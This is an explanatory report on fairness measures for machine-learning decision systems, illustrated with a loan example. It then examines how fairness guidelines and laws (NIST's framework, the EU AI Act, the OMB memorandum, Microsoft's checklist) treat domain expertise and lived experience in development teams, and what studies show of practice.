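# AI fairness guidelines and the role of domain expertise and lived experience in development teams

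## Fairness measures and the two kinds of knowledge

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a treatment or a benefit. These models learn from past cases to score new ones, and their scores can favour one group over another even if nobody intended it. Fairness guidelines are checklists, frameworks, standards and legal rules meant to help developers find and reduce such unfair treatment. Besides covering data, many recommend that developers work with subject-matter experts and with affected people, meaning those about whom the system will make or inform decisions. This advice rests on the idea that both groups know things a team of engineers does not, and that their knowledge can make a system fairer. Whether it can depends partly on how fairness is defined.

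### How a model comes to favour one group

A developer who wants a model to assess loan applications starts with records of past borrowers. Each record contains inputs (income, postcode, length of credit history) and a label, here whether the borrower repaid. The training procedure searches for the combination of inputs that best predicts the label, and the finished model applies that combination to new applicants. The procedure does not distinguish patterns a lender may properly use from patterns that result from past injustice.

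Differences between groups can have several sources. Some labels are human judgements, such as a manager's rating of an employee, and reflect the manager's prejudices. Others are proxy labels, which measure one thing in place of another, such as arrests in place of crimes. A group may have so few records that the model fits it badly. The groups may also differ in how often the outcome occurs, for reasons that may themselves be unjust. The shortage of records, which people often blame first, may matter less than they think. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments that injected controlled faults into training sets, in which even a large shortage of records for one group hardly changed the share of qualified people whom the model approved. The experiments used tables of data much like a lender's, so the result may not apply to other tasks, such as face recognition.

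A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination. Hiding it from a model does not prevent discrimination because other inputs encode the same information, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. The Stanford MS&E 125 course notes *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* give the example of ZIP code, which can correlate with both race and the outcome. A team that deletes the attribute also can no longer check how each group fares.

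### Two measures and one loan

Two measures come up again and again in this field. Write A for an applicant's group, Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay, and Ŷ = 1 for an approval. The demographic parity ratio compares approval rates and ignores who would repay. In the form that Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* gives (Fairlearn is an open-source toolkit for measuring fairness), it is

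demographic parity ratio = lowest P(Ŷ = 1 given A = a) ÷ highest P(Ŷ = 1 given A = a),

where a runs over the groups. A value of 1 means equal approval rates. The equal opportunity difference looks only at people who deserve a yes:

equal opportunity difference = highest P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1, A = a) − lowest P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1, A = a).

A value of 0 means no gap. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced the idea with lending in mind. They proposed that people who would repay a loan should have an equal chance of getting one, whatever happens to those who would default.

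Suppose group A has 500 applicants, of whom 250 would repay, and group B has 500, of whom 150 would. A model that approves exactly those who would repay approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B, so the parity ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. Every applicant who would repay gets a loan, in both groups, so the equal opportunity difference is 0. Although the model makes no mistakes, it scores poorly on the parity ratio and perfectly on the equal opportunity difference.

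A lender who wanted a ratio of 1 could get there in several ways.

| Policy | Approved in A (would repay / default) | Approved in B (would repay / default) | Parity ratio | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve exactly those who would repay | 250 / 0 | 150 / 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Approve the best 200 in each group | 200 / 0 | 150 / 50 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Approve the best 250 in each group | 250 / 0 | 150 / 100 | 1 | 0 |
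| Approve the best 250 in A, draw 250 in B by lot | 250 / 0 | about 75 / 175 | 1 | about 0.5 |

The lottery illustrates Hardt and colleagues' objection to demographic parity. A lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and the resulting defaults in group B then seem to justify refusing that group later. Approving the best 250 applicants in each group scores perfectly on both measures, even though 100 of the loans, all in group B, will go bad. Equalized odds, a stricter measure, would reveal the problem because it requires the groups to match in both the share of repayers approved and the share of defaulters approved. Here, the share of defaulters approved is 0% in A and 29% in B.

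A better model cannot reconcile equal approval rates with equalized odds when base rates differ, unless it is useless to the lender. Let t be the share of repayers a model approves, f the share of defaulters it approves, and p the share of a group who would repay (the group's base rate). The group's approval rate is then tp + f(1 − p). Equalized odds requires t and f to be the same in both groups, so with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the approval rates differ by (t − f) × (0.5 − 0.3). They match only when t = f, which means the model approves defaulters as readily as repayers. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) confirms that the conflict disappears when base rates are equal, and proposes addressing the social causes of the imbalance. Equalizing base rates in the data is quicker but less reliable. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help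 and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues in which hiring data resampled this way seemed to reach parity on the usual measures, while a disparity of about 10% remained in audit-study data.

### Why the data cannot choose

The table does not rank the four policies. To rank them, a lender first needs to know why fewer people in group B repay. If earlier lenders charged them higher interest on the same incomes, the gap between 250 and 150 results from an injustice, and a lender who treats it as a plain fact will repeat that injustice. According to Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, demographic parity is a sensible measure if the data misrepresent the world or accurately represent an unjust one, while using equalized odds means assuming that the label is a good measurement of what matters. The lender cannot tell which assumption holds from the spreadsheet of applicants,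 which would look the same either way.

The lender also needs to know what a loan does to someone who cannot repay it. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) points out that the classical measures implicitly treat a positive decision as equally good for everyone who gets it. For the 100 extra borrowers in group B, approval might mean a second chance or a ruined credit record. A debt adviser, or someone who has been unable to repay a loan, may know which is more common. Even then, someone still has to judge who should bear the consequences of mistakes, and most of the real disagreement is about that judgement.

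A more practical difficulty is that real lenders never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. They can always compute the parity ratio, which uses only their decisions, but the equal opportunity difference also requires repayment outcomes, which they have only for the people they approved.

Fairness results also depend on the level at which one counts. Fairlearn gives the example of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Men were more likely than women to be admitted overall, but only four of 85 departments showed a bias against women. The overall gap arose because women tended to apply to the departments that were hardest to get into. Deciding whether to count by university or by department requires knowledge of how admissions work.

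In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) report over 20 existing fairness measures, many of which conflict. According to Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, teams have no clear guidance for choosing among them, tend to follow legal requirements or their organisation's habits, and commonly treat a parity ratio above 0.8 as fair. That threshold comes from the "four-fifths rule" in US employment law, where a lower ratio counts as initial evidence of discrimination, but a court would still look for a causal link. Fairlearn considers it a clear mistake to use the threshold outside that setting. In the loan example, the error-free model fails the test. To pass it, a lender who kept approving all 250 repayers in group A would have to make 50 bad loans in group B. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in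 Criminal Justice* (2026) reports data scientists' conclusion that those who control the algorithms define fairness.

All the measures so far compare groups. Individual fairness, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues put forward in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), requires a system to treat similar people alike. Someone must then define who counts as similar for the task, and Dwork and her colleagues expected a regulator to impose that definition or a civil rights organisation to propose one.

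### Expertise, experience and identity

Domain expertise is knowledge of the field in which a system operates, gained through training or professional practice. Examples are a doctor's knowledge of medicine and a benefits caseworker's knowledge of benefits. But researchers use the word "expert" loosely. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 machine learning papers on systems that involved experts or non-experts, and 51 of the papers gave no explicit criteria for either. In one of them, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate.

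Lived experience is the knowledge a person has from being in the situation the system deals with, such as claiming benefits or living with a disability. Patrick Casey, in an essay that The Living Library reposted, finds little consensus about the term's meaning. He quotes a campaign group, the Lived Experience Leaders Movement, which defines it as direct, first-hand experience of a social issue or injustice. *What is Lived Experience?* (Guerrero Ramirez, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a guide for staff of the US health department, uses the term more broadly. It includes relatives of people in a programme, and it defines lived experience as knowledge from a person's "perspective, personal identities, and history", beyond what work or education has taught them.

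Including identities in the definition makes it easy to confuse identity with knowledge. Demographic identity is membership of a group, such as women or people over sixty. It makes some experiences more likely, and standpoint theory (the view that social position shapes what people can know) builds partly on this link. But a manager who has counted the women on a team has not yet learned what any of them knows about the subject.

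People don't fit neatly into these categories. A nurse who is also a patient, for example, brings both kinds of knowledge to a team working on a model that ranks emergency patients by urgency. She can draw on her work to explain how tired staff respond to a score at three in the morning, and on her experience as a patient to explain what it is like to wait in pain with a low one. But her experience as a patient is unusual because she knows the vocabulary and probably the staff, and it differs from that of a patient who speaks little English.

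A woman engineer who has never applied for the loan in question shares a protected attribute with half the applicants, but she has neither expertise in lending nor lived experience of it. If she once took a career break, she may notice that the model penalises gaps in employment, but she would be drawing on lived experience of career breaks, not of borrowing. Studies also blur this distinction. Of the 18 "decision subjects" in the credit study by Luo and colleagues, 12 had previously had a loan approved, 5 had no experience of loans and 1 did not say. The breakdown has no category for people whom a lender had turned down. The five with no experience could become applicants later, but they gave the study an outsider's opinion of lending.

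Advisers at a charity that speaks for benefit claimants may have handled hundreds of claims without ever making one. This gives them domain expertise that no single claimant has, because they see patterns across cases, though only among people who ask for help. The charity's standing to represent claimants is a separate matter that depends on whether claimants chose it or can correct it.

### In the team, consulted, or deciding

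Having relevant knowledge does not necessarily give people authority over a system. A former borrower whom the lender hires as a tester belongs to the development team but may have no say over which fairness measure it uses. A panel of borrowers that meets for an afternoon gives advice, which the team is free to ignore. If the lender cannot launch without the panel's consent, the panel can block the launch, even though none of its members is on the payroll. The word "participation" covers every arrangement by which outsiders influence a system, from a single workshop to a power of veto, so readers learn little from it unless they also know what happens when the outsiders and the team disagree.

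Díaz and Smith make a similar distinction between experts. In their terms, a consultant offers insight into the problem without helping to design any part of the model, while a designer helps decide what the system should do or how it should work. They counted 18 instances of experts as consultants and 4 as designers. The University of Sydney's *illuminating lived experience* separates research that draws on lived experience from co-design, which requires the people concerned to be involved as deeply as possible throughout.

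### Where the knowledge can enter

The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Fairness as a contextual and multi-valent concept* covers a project from first plans to daily use, and most of the stages below come from it.

1. Planning, when someone decides whether to build the system at all. Police may want live facial recognition for public safety, while communities with a history of heavy surveillance may object to any version of it, however accurate.
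2. Problem formulation, when the team turns a goal into something a model can predict. Domain experts can say whether a proxy label tracks the real aim, and affected people whom it would miss.
3. Collecting data and choosing inputs. Someone who knows the population can tell whether the sample resembles it. Leaving measures of deprivation out of a diagnostic model, or lumping several ethnic groups together, can change who benefits.
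4. Labelling. Annotators, the people who label the examples from which a model learns, bring their own judgement to each one.
5. Choosing the model and the fairness measure. The most accurate model overall may be worse than its rivals for a small group, and the institute advises developers to ask the wider team, and affected people where possible, whether that trade is acceptable.
6. Evaluation, when raters judge the outputs of the finished model and testers compare its errors across groups.
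7. Use. A social worker with a score for a child's risk may come to think only about whether to take the child into care, and lose sight of support that could keep the family together. Staff can also trust a score too much, or disregard it altogether.

An error in problem formulation is especially hard to fix later, because the equal opportunity difference does not test whether the model's target is the right one. A model can show no gap between groups and still predict the wrong thing. Experts rarely take part in problem formulation. In the papers that Díaz and Smith reviewed, experts took part in it 4 times, compared with 44 times for data collection.

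## What fairness guidelines ask of development teams

In the projects that Díaz and Smith reviewed, experts mostly became involved at data collection, when a team has usually already decided what its model will predict. Fairness guidelines generally recommend involving both experts and affected people earlier, while the team can still change or drop its plans. The guidelines differ on whether these people should join the team or only advise it, and on what a developer must do to show that it listened. Those that call for the most participation generally have the least legal force.

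The most detailed request is the *AI Fairness Checklist* by Madaio and colleagues, which Microsoft publishes and which accompanies a 2020 research paper. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), written at the Alan Turing Institute, is a workbook of training exercises for British civil servants. In its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats fairness as one of several qualities of a trustworthy system. All three texts are voluntary. The EU's AI Act (2024) is a binding regulation, though parts of it only encourage action. In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, binds federal agencies.

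| Text | Who takes part | When | On the team or consulted | Legal force | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madaio and colleagues' checklist | Members of stakeholder groups, domain experts, employees | First idea, definitions, prototype, finished system | Consulted, apart from the team's own members | None | The team's own notes, with reasons for any harm it cannot remove |
| Leslie and colleagues' workbook | Civil servants in workshops | Exercises cover data, design, choice of measure and use | Neither: it trains existing staff | None | A bias self-assessment and a fairness position statement |
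| NIST's framework | A diverse team; domain experts, users and affected communities | Throughout, with consultation "as necessary" during assessment | Both | Voluntary | A record of who took part in establishing the context |
| AI Act, duty to deal with bias in high-risk systems | The provider; the duty names nobody else | Mainly work on data | Not specified | Binding, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Compliance with the Act's requirements, which a provider can show through a recognised standard |
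| AI Act, Article 95 | Diverse development teams and stakeholders | Design and development | Both | Voluntary codes of conduct | Whatever the code lays down |
| OMB memorandum, April 2025 | End users, the public and an independent reviewer inside the agency | Design, development and use, "where appropriate" | Consulted | Binding on federal agencies for high-impact uses | A written impact assessment, with the reviewer's comments and a signature accepting the risk |

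### Consultation and its timing

Madaio and colleagues divide a project into six stages and tell the team to seek views in four of them. The team should ask first about its initial idea for the system, then its plans for the data and fairness criteria, then a prototype, and finally the version it plans to launch. Each time, it should ask members of stakeholder groups, subject-matter experts, and its own members and other employees. Stakeholders include people who will use the system as well as those it will affect, such as the branch managers who will use a loan model's scores and the applicants who will receive them.

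In the first round, which is the most far-reaching, the team should consider whether some groups would prefer the system not to exist, and what they would like instead. After every round, the team revises its plans. If it cannot remove a possible harm, it writes down why and considers abandoning the project. The team therefore has to answer objections, but it also decides whether its answers are good enough.

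By the second round, the team has already drafted its fairness criteria and decided how large a deviation from them it will accept. A lender's team might ask a debt adviser to comment on its choice of the equal opportunity difference, with a tolerance of 0.05. The adviser could object that approving good borrowers at equal rates across groups is irrelevant if the loans ruin borrowers who can't repay, but it is easier to argue about whether the tolerance should be 0.03 than to question the criterion itself.

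Madaio and colleagues also want the team to test the system with a range of stakeholders even after it has met its fairness criteria, because the criteria may not cover every harm. After launch, the team stops holding scheduled consultations and relies on complaints and comments, outside audits, and watching for groups it had not expected to affect.

NIST gives organisations more discretion. *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of NIST's framework that lists what organisations should achieve, includes an item (Govern 5.1) on policies for collecting and using feedback from people outside the team. The next item calls for the team to regularly incorporate "adjudicated" feedback, meaning comments that somebody in the organisation has already decided deserve attention. Another item (Measure 1.3) calls for organisations to consult domain experts, users and affected communities when assessing their measurements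 of risk, but only as necessary given the organisation's own risk tolerance. A lender that sets a high risk tolerance could therefore conclude that it need not consult anyone, which is odd because its applicants bear much of the risk.

Under NIST's framework, organisations should gather outside perspectives while they are still working out what the system is for and where it might do harm, before first deciding whether to go ahead. NIST expects these perspectives to help a team check its assumptions about how people will use the system and recognise when it is not working, but allows the amount of outside engagement to vary with the system's risk, the internal team's make-up and the organisation's policies.

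The Turing workbook, by contrast, is mainly meant to teach. Leslie and colleagues hold that fairness has many reasonable meanings, with equality and non-discrimination at its core, and that its application depends on context. In their workshops, civil servants practise on examples from healthcare. They trace how real patterns of discrimination could distort a dataset, look for bias at each stage of design, choose a definition of fairness for a given use, and correct faults in how staff use a system. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, helped to test the exercises. The case studies refer to no specific AI project, so the workbook is easy to reuse, but a group can finish the exercises without meeting anyone its own system will affect. The institute's advice to ask affected people about trade-offs "where possible" applies to the real project afterwards.

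### A place on the team

NIST is unusually direct about who should be on the team. Govern 3.1 calls for a diverse team to inform decisions about risk, and gives demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds as examples of diversity. A team can have some of these kinds of diversity and lack others. Eight engineers of mixed sex, age and ethnicity are demographically diverse but may know nothing about medicine. A team of senior doctors and IT staff from one hospital covers more disciplines, but its members might have similar demographics. Because the list consists of examples, either team could argue that it qualifies.

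Map 1.2 is stricter. It calls for the people who establish the system's context to be demographically diverse and to have broad expertise in both the domain and "user experience", with a record of who took part. This comes closest to requiring domain expertise within the development team. Whether it also requires lived experience is less clear. In the software industry, "user experience" usually refers to a design profession, and someone who designs loan application forms may never have needed a loan. The people affected by a system may also not be its users, since the user of a credit model, for example, is the bank rather than the applicant.

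Elsewhere in the framework, NIST's *Audience* (2023) describes a primary audience that designs, deploys and evaluates AI systems and should "ideally" consist of teams that mix disciplines and demographic groups. Affected individuals and communities belong to a second audience, alongside advocacy groups, researchers and trade associations, which informs the first. They can explain the context, help others understand possible harms and even "designate boundaries" for what a system may do, but the items on feedback and consultation leave the decision with the organisation. Domain experts have a more practical role in NIST's *Appendix A*, where they guide design and development and interpret a system's outputs for the people who test it and assess its impact.

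NIST wants diverse teams on the grounds that they share ideas and assumptions more openly, which gives them more chances to notice problems. This claim is about discussion within a team, and better discussion may not improve a model's fairness measures. The framework's companion playbook recommends policies and hiring practices that produce both demographic diversity and a range of domain expertise, and says staff should be able to raise concerns without fear of reprisal. It also warns that an organisation's unstated incentives can cancel the benefits of diversity if senior leaders are not committed. For example, a nurse on the team who notices a bad proxy label can do little if her manager has promised a delivery date that leaves no time to fix it.

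The framework from BSA, a trade association for software companies, calls for companies to set up a team with diverse perspectives and lived experiences, and to consult outsiders as necessary where the team lacks that diversity. Small companies need an option like this, because a team of five cannot include every group that a benefits system will affect. But consultation is only a partial substitute, because outsiders mostly hear the questions the team thought to ask, while team members see small decisions as they come up, such as how to treat a missing address.

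The AI Act mainly encourages diversity and participation rather than requiring them. Its preamble defines "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" partly as including diverse actors in the development and use of AI (European Union, 2024), so a system built without them would fall short of the principle whatever its error rates. The preamble presents this principle as a basis for codes of conduct. A later passage, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says such codes might cover diverse development teams, "including gender balance", and participation by bodies such as companies, civil society organisations, universities, trade unions and consumer groups. Gender balance concerns identity rather than knowledge. The listed participants are all organisations, so an individual benefit claimant would probably need one of them to speak for her.

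### What the law requires

Article 95 of the AI Act covers voluntary codes of conduct and mentions inclusive and diverse development teams, stakeholders' participation in design, and attention to the effects on vulnerable people. It doesn't require a company that signs no code to do any of this.

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and credit. Providers are roughly the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. According to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act, these providers must establish practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that are likely to affect health and safety, have a negative impact on fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. This duty applies regardless of the staff's expertise or lived experience.

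The 2026 amendments made this work easier for teams that need data on protected attributes. European law otherwise restricts the use of sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health. As the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, then limit the data's reuse, secure it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The amendments extend this permission to organisations that use AI systems, known as deployers, and to systems outside the high-risk class. They leave developers to decide whether to consult the people affected.

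Article 27 of the Act also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for some uses. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows how this works for police who want to use live facial recognition in public places. They must first complete the assessment, register the system and get authorisation from a court or an independent authority, but these conditions do not require them to meet the people the cameras will scan. In urgent cases, police may start before registration and authorisation, but not before completing the assessment.

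Article 4 of the Act originally obliged providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", meaning an understanding of AI systems and the harm they can cause. The 2026 amendments softened this into a duty to take measures that support AI literacy. Neither version requires domain expertise. A course in AI literacy might help a caseworker to question a risk score, but it would not teach an engineer how benefits work.

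US federal agencies follow memoranda on AI from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) calls these "intermediate instruments", meaning tools that turn broad principles into procedures officials can follow. The April 2025 memorandum applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect such things as a person's rights, credit, housing or access to public services. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that covers privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it.

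The memorandum is weaker on participation. Agencies must give end users and the public a way to submit feedback, where appropriate, and must use that feedback in their decisions. OMB suggests several methods, from public hearings to a sheet headed "Tell Us About Your Experience". Such a sheet reaches people who know the system exists and have time to write, so it will probably miss someone who lost a benefit without learning that a model was involved.

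The memorandum does more to bring in domain expertise. Large agencies must have an AI governance board with members from offices such as legal counsel, privacy and civil rights and, when relevant, the officials responsible for implementing AI in the agency's programme offices. The board should consult outside experts as needed, partly for their knowledge of a particular sector. These experts advise a board that oversees the whole agency, and the memorandum does not place them on development teams.

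Agencies must pause or stop a high-impact use of AI that fails the minimum requirements, according to the law firm Hunton in *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. There are exceptions for small pilots, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously obstruct critical operations, but the agency must publish a summary of its reasons.

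Discrimination law applies whichever guideline a team follows. The workbook by Leslie and colleagues explains the UK's Equality Act 2010, which forbids treating people worse because of a protected attribute and using neutral-looking rules that unfairly disadvantage a protected group. Under a law of this kind, a developer is responsible for its system's effects, and having a diverse team would not excuse a discriminatory model.

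### Where the texts stand in late 2026

The NIST framework is under revision for political reasons. In July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The framework does mention diversity. An executive order issued alongside the plan, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directed OMB to write guidance for judging whether AI is "unbiased". According to FedScoop's *Trump AI Action Plan details race with China*, a senior official called DEI the "main" target of the accompanying effort to change which AI companies agencies buy from.

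In August 2026 NIST's website still described the revised version as in progress, and the 2023 text remained available beneath a notice about the instruction. A team that adopts the framework now is therefore using wording that the government has told NIST to change. Govern 3.1 looks the most likely to change, because the heading above it names diversity, equity and inclusion. If NIST deleted the whole item, its references to disciplines and expertise would disappear along with demographics. Map 1.2 could lose its demographic clause and keep the one about domain expertise. Measure 1.3, on consulting experts and affected communities, uses none of the disputed words and could stay unchanged. The revision might then keep the guidance on consultation but remove most of what NIST wrote about the team itself.

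The April 2025 OMB memorandum replaced one the Biden administration issued in March 2024. It gave agencies 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they were following the minimum practices for high-impact AI.

European lawmakers have postponed the AI Act's binding rules for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026, entered into force on 27 July, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as credit scoring and recruitment. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

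Missing technical standards are one reason for the delay. European standards bodies write "harmonised standards", and a provider who follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. The European Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. The rest were still under development, including prEN 18283, the draft standard on bias.

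That draft may eventually matter more to development teams than Article 95 does. A company that wants the presumption of compliance has a strong reason to do whatever the bias standard requires. Many providers will consult affected people, or show that someone with knowledge of the field checked the labels, if the final version requires it, but the legal incentive will favour statistical tests if those are all it requires.

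### A team with neither kind of knowledge

Suppose six software engineers are building the lender's model. None of them has worked in lending or had trouble with debt, and they don't consult anyone.

The engineers could still examine the data, compare approval and error rates across groups, correct the gaps they found and keep records, as the AI Act's bias duty requires. It is harder to say whether they had complied, because the duty covers biases likely to harm people's rights, and a team can only look for the biases it has thought of. If the lender were a federal agency, the OMB memorandum would also require an independent reviewer, a feedback channel and oversight by a board, but it would not require the engineers to know anything about lending or debt.

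The voluntary texts would be harder for the engineers to satisfy, but only if they adopted them in full. NIST lets organisations choose among its items, so the engineers could leave out the difficult ones. If they adopted every item, they would fail Map 1.2 because they would have no domain expertise to record. They might still meet Govern 3.1 if they differed enough in age, sex and background to count as a diverse team. They could complete the Turing exercises but not the checklist of Madaio and colleagues, because its four rounds of consultation and two of user testing require other people. Teams may remove checklist items that do not apply to their system, but a lender could not plausibly claim that its loan model has no stakeholders.

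Engineers with neither domain expertise nor lived experience can fully follow the checklist by Madaio and colleagues as long as they consult people who have them. The checklist does not require anyone with either to join the team, and Madaio and colleagues add that completing every item will not guarantee fairness.

Development teams can follow the wording of fairness guidelines more easily than they can do the work the guidelines require. Engineers can, on their own, calculate any fairness measure for which they have data, describe their datasets, build a way to shut the system down and watch for changes after launch. They need help when the guidelines require a judgement about the world.

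Several of these judgements depend mainly on domain expertise. Using the checklist, the team examines whether its assumptions are justified when it turns a general aim into data and criteria. One of the lender's assumptions is that past repayment is a fair test of a good borrower. A credit specialist who knew that some borrowers had been charged higher interest rates than others could dispute this. Interpreting outputs, which NIST asks domain experts to do, also takes expertise because someone has to recognise when a pattern of refusals makes no sense.

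Lived experience matters more when the team lists possible harms or considers whether a group would rather have no system at all. Engineers can write plausible answers to both questions. They will probably think of wrongful refusals, but may not think of the applicant who takes a second, worse loan while waiting for an appeal, or the one who would accept a slower decision for the chance to explain a bad year to a person. A retired loan officer might remember examples of the first applicant, but could only guess how many applicants would choose the slower decision.

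Neither domain expertise nor lived experience settles which fairness measure to use or how large a gap to accept, and none of the texts in the table gives affected people the final decision.

The required paperwork would not reliably reveal what the engineers had missed. NIST asks for a record of who took part, which shows only that they attended, and Madaio and colleagues ask for written reasons, which a team can produce without consulting anyone else. An auditor reading a list of harms could not tell from the list alone whether borrowers had supplied it or six engineers had invented it.

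## Who takes part in practice and how much say they have

Most real teams, unlike the six engineers building the lender's model, consult someone, but studies of practitioners suggest that they usually consult colleagues, managers or clients. People affected by a system seldom take part, and when they do, somebody else usually makes the decision.

### Who makes fairness decisions

For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners, including engineers, researchers and data scientists, from projects across 23 countries. They asked who interprets fairness requirements, that is, who turns a demand like "treat applicants fairly" into something a team can build and test. Nine interviewees said technical staff and domain experts do this work, seven said mixed teams that could include testers,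 designers and clients, and four said managers, but none of these categories is for people affected by the AI.

We can learn little about domain expertise from the figure of nine, because a team made up only of engineers would fall into the same category. Answers to another question suggest that experts play a smaller part. When Boufaied and colleagues asked how a concern about fairness becomes a requirement, ten people described starting from the data, for example by looking for imbalances, and only two described asking stakeholders or experts. Ten people mentioned stakeholders or experts when explaining how they collect requirements, but some of those ten meant their supervisors or other staff.

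Some interviewees knew too little about fairness to interpret it well on their own. One said he had never heard of it before, and another thought a model was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. Ten said their organisations kept no official record of fairness requirements. Boufaied and colleagues recruited volunteers through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and an answer could fall into several categories or none, so nine in 26 is not an estimate for the industry. Practitioners also told Malone-Gawu (2025), who interviewed nine for the dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, that without binding rules each team or company sets its own definition of fairness.

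Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024) found that developers were in charge in the Dutch public sector too (*Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*). They interviewed 11 developers, managers and advisers, ten working on social security and one on education. Developers made decisions that looked technical, such as which inputs to use, often without guidance from a domain expert. In one project, a municipality helped define the performance measures, but two developers made the final choice. One manager relied on technical colleagues to judge when error rates and bias were acceptable, and described this as "a bit of a grey area".

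Some of these decisions were about policy, such as which kind of error matters more. In fraud detection, accusing an innocent person can do more damage than missing a fraudster. In a scheme that offers help, overlooking someone in need can be worse than helping someone who would have managed without it. One adviser said that users and policy-makers found it hard to see that even a "true positive" is open to interpretation, since the person flagged might be a fraudster or might have been unable to fill in the forms properly. A caseworker may be able to tell which is the case, while a developer who takes the label as given will count both as successes.

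Interviewees rarely mentioned citizens. They referred 189 times to developers and 22 times to the people whose data the systems used, and these counts could include remarks that someone was not involved. Dankloff and colleagues acknowledge that interviewees may have forgotten people who did take part. The sample is also small and comes from one country.

Practitioners had recognised the gap in their knowledge some years earlier. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched 11 of them try out Fairlearn and a similar IBM package on the task of predicting which Portuguese school pupils needed extra tutoring. Nine participants assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute, and seven of those tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such attributes, even though other inputs can reveal them. One participant,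 a former teacher, suspected that parents' education could influence a teacher's view of a child.

Several participants wanted to consult education experts, but the toolkits had a more immediate influence on their work. Five of the seven who had planned to predict a number switched to sorting pupils into categories because the toolkits supported that better. In an accompanying survey, 27 people answered a question about which experts they would bring in on a fairness problem, and 21 chose legal and regulatory experts, 20 chose business domain experts and 14 chose experts in reputational risk. These answers describe what people intended to do, and 14 of 24 respondents agreed that they would look for the fastest available solution. The participants who tried the toolkits were also doing an exercise, without the colleagues they would normally work with.

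Outsiders influence some systems early on. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) mapped 131 participatory AI projects and found participation in problem formulation in 85 of them, in evaluation in 57 and in model development in 9. Díaz and Smith, by contrast, found that experts mostly joined later, at data collection. The two counts cover different kinds of work. Mushkani included a project only if public documents described a way for affected people, their representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions, and universities and nonprofits led many of the projects. The map therefore shows when outsiders take part in projects whose teams had already decided to involve them.

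### From labelling to a veto

Paid annotators usually have the least power. They make many small judgements, such as whether a benefit claim looks suspicious, but the development team chooses the possible labels, writes the instructions and settles disagreements. An annotator may therefore know something the labels cannot express. If the only choices are "suspicious" and "not suspicious", she cannot record that a claimant probably misunderstood the form. People whose posts or records end up in training data without their knowledge have even less influence. Birhane and colleagues, in *Power to the People?* (2022), do not count them as participants, because participants must know they are taking part.

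A workshop usually gives people a few hours to explain what they know. The organisers decide whom to invite and what to ask, and the team decides what to do with the answers. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, analysed 22 documents about three American public systems, one of which scores families in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for the risk of child maltreatment. The county reported six community meetings about the project. An evaluation listed the outside stakeholders as agency staff, caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Families whose data the tool uses did not appear as participants in any of the documents. Some may have attended without being named, but the county's evidence of community engagement mostly shows that it consulted professionals.

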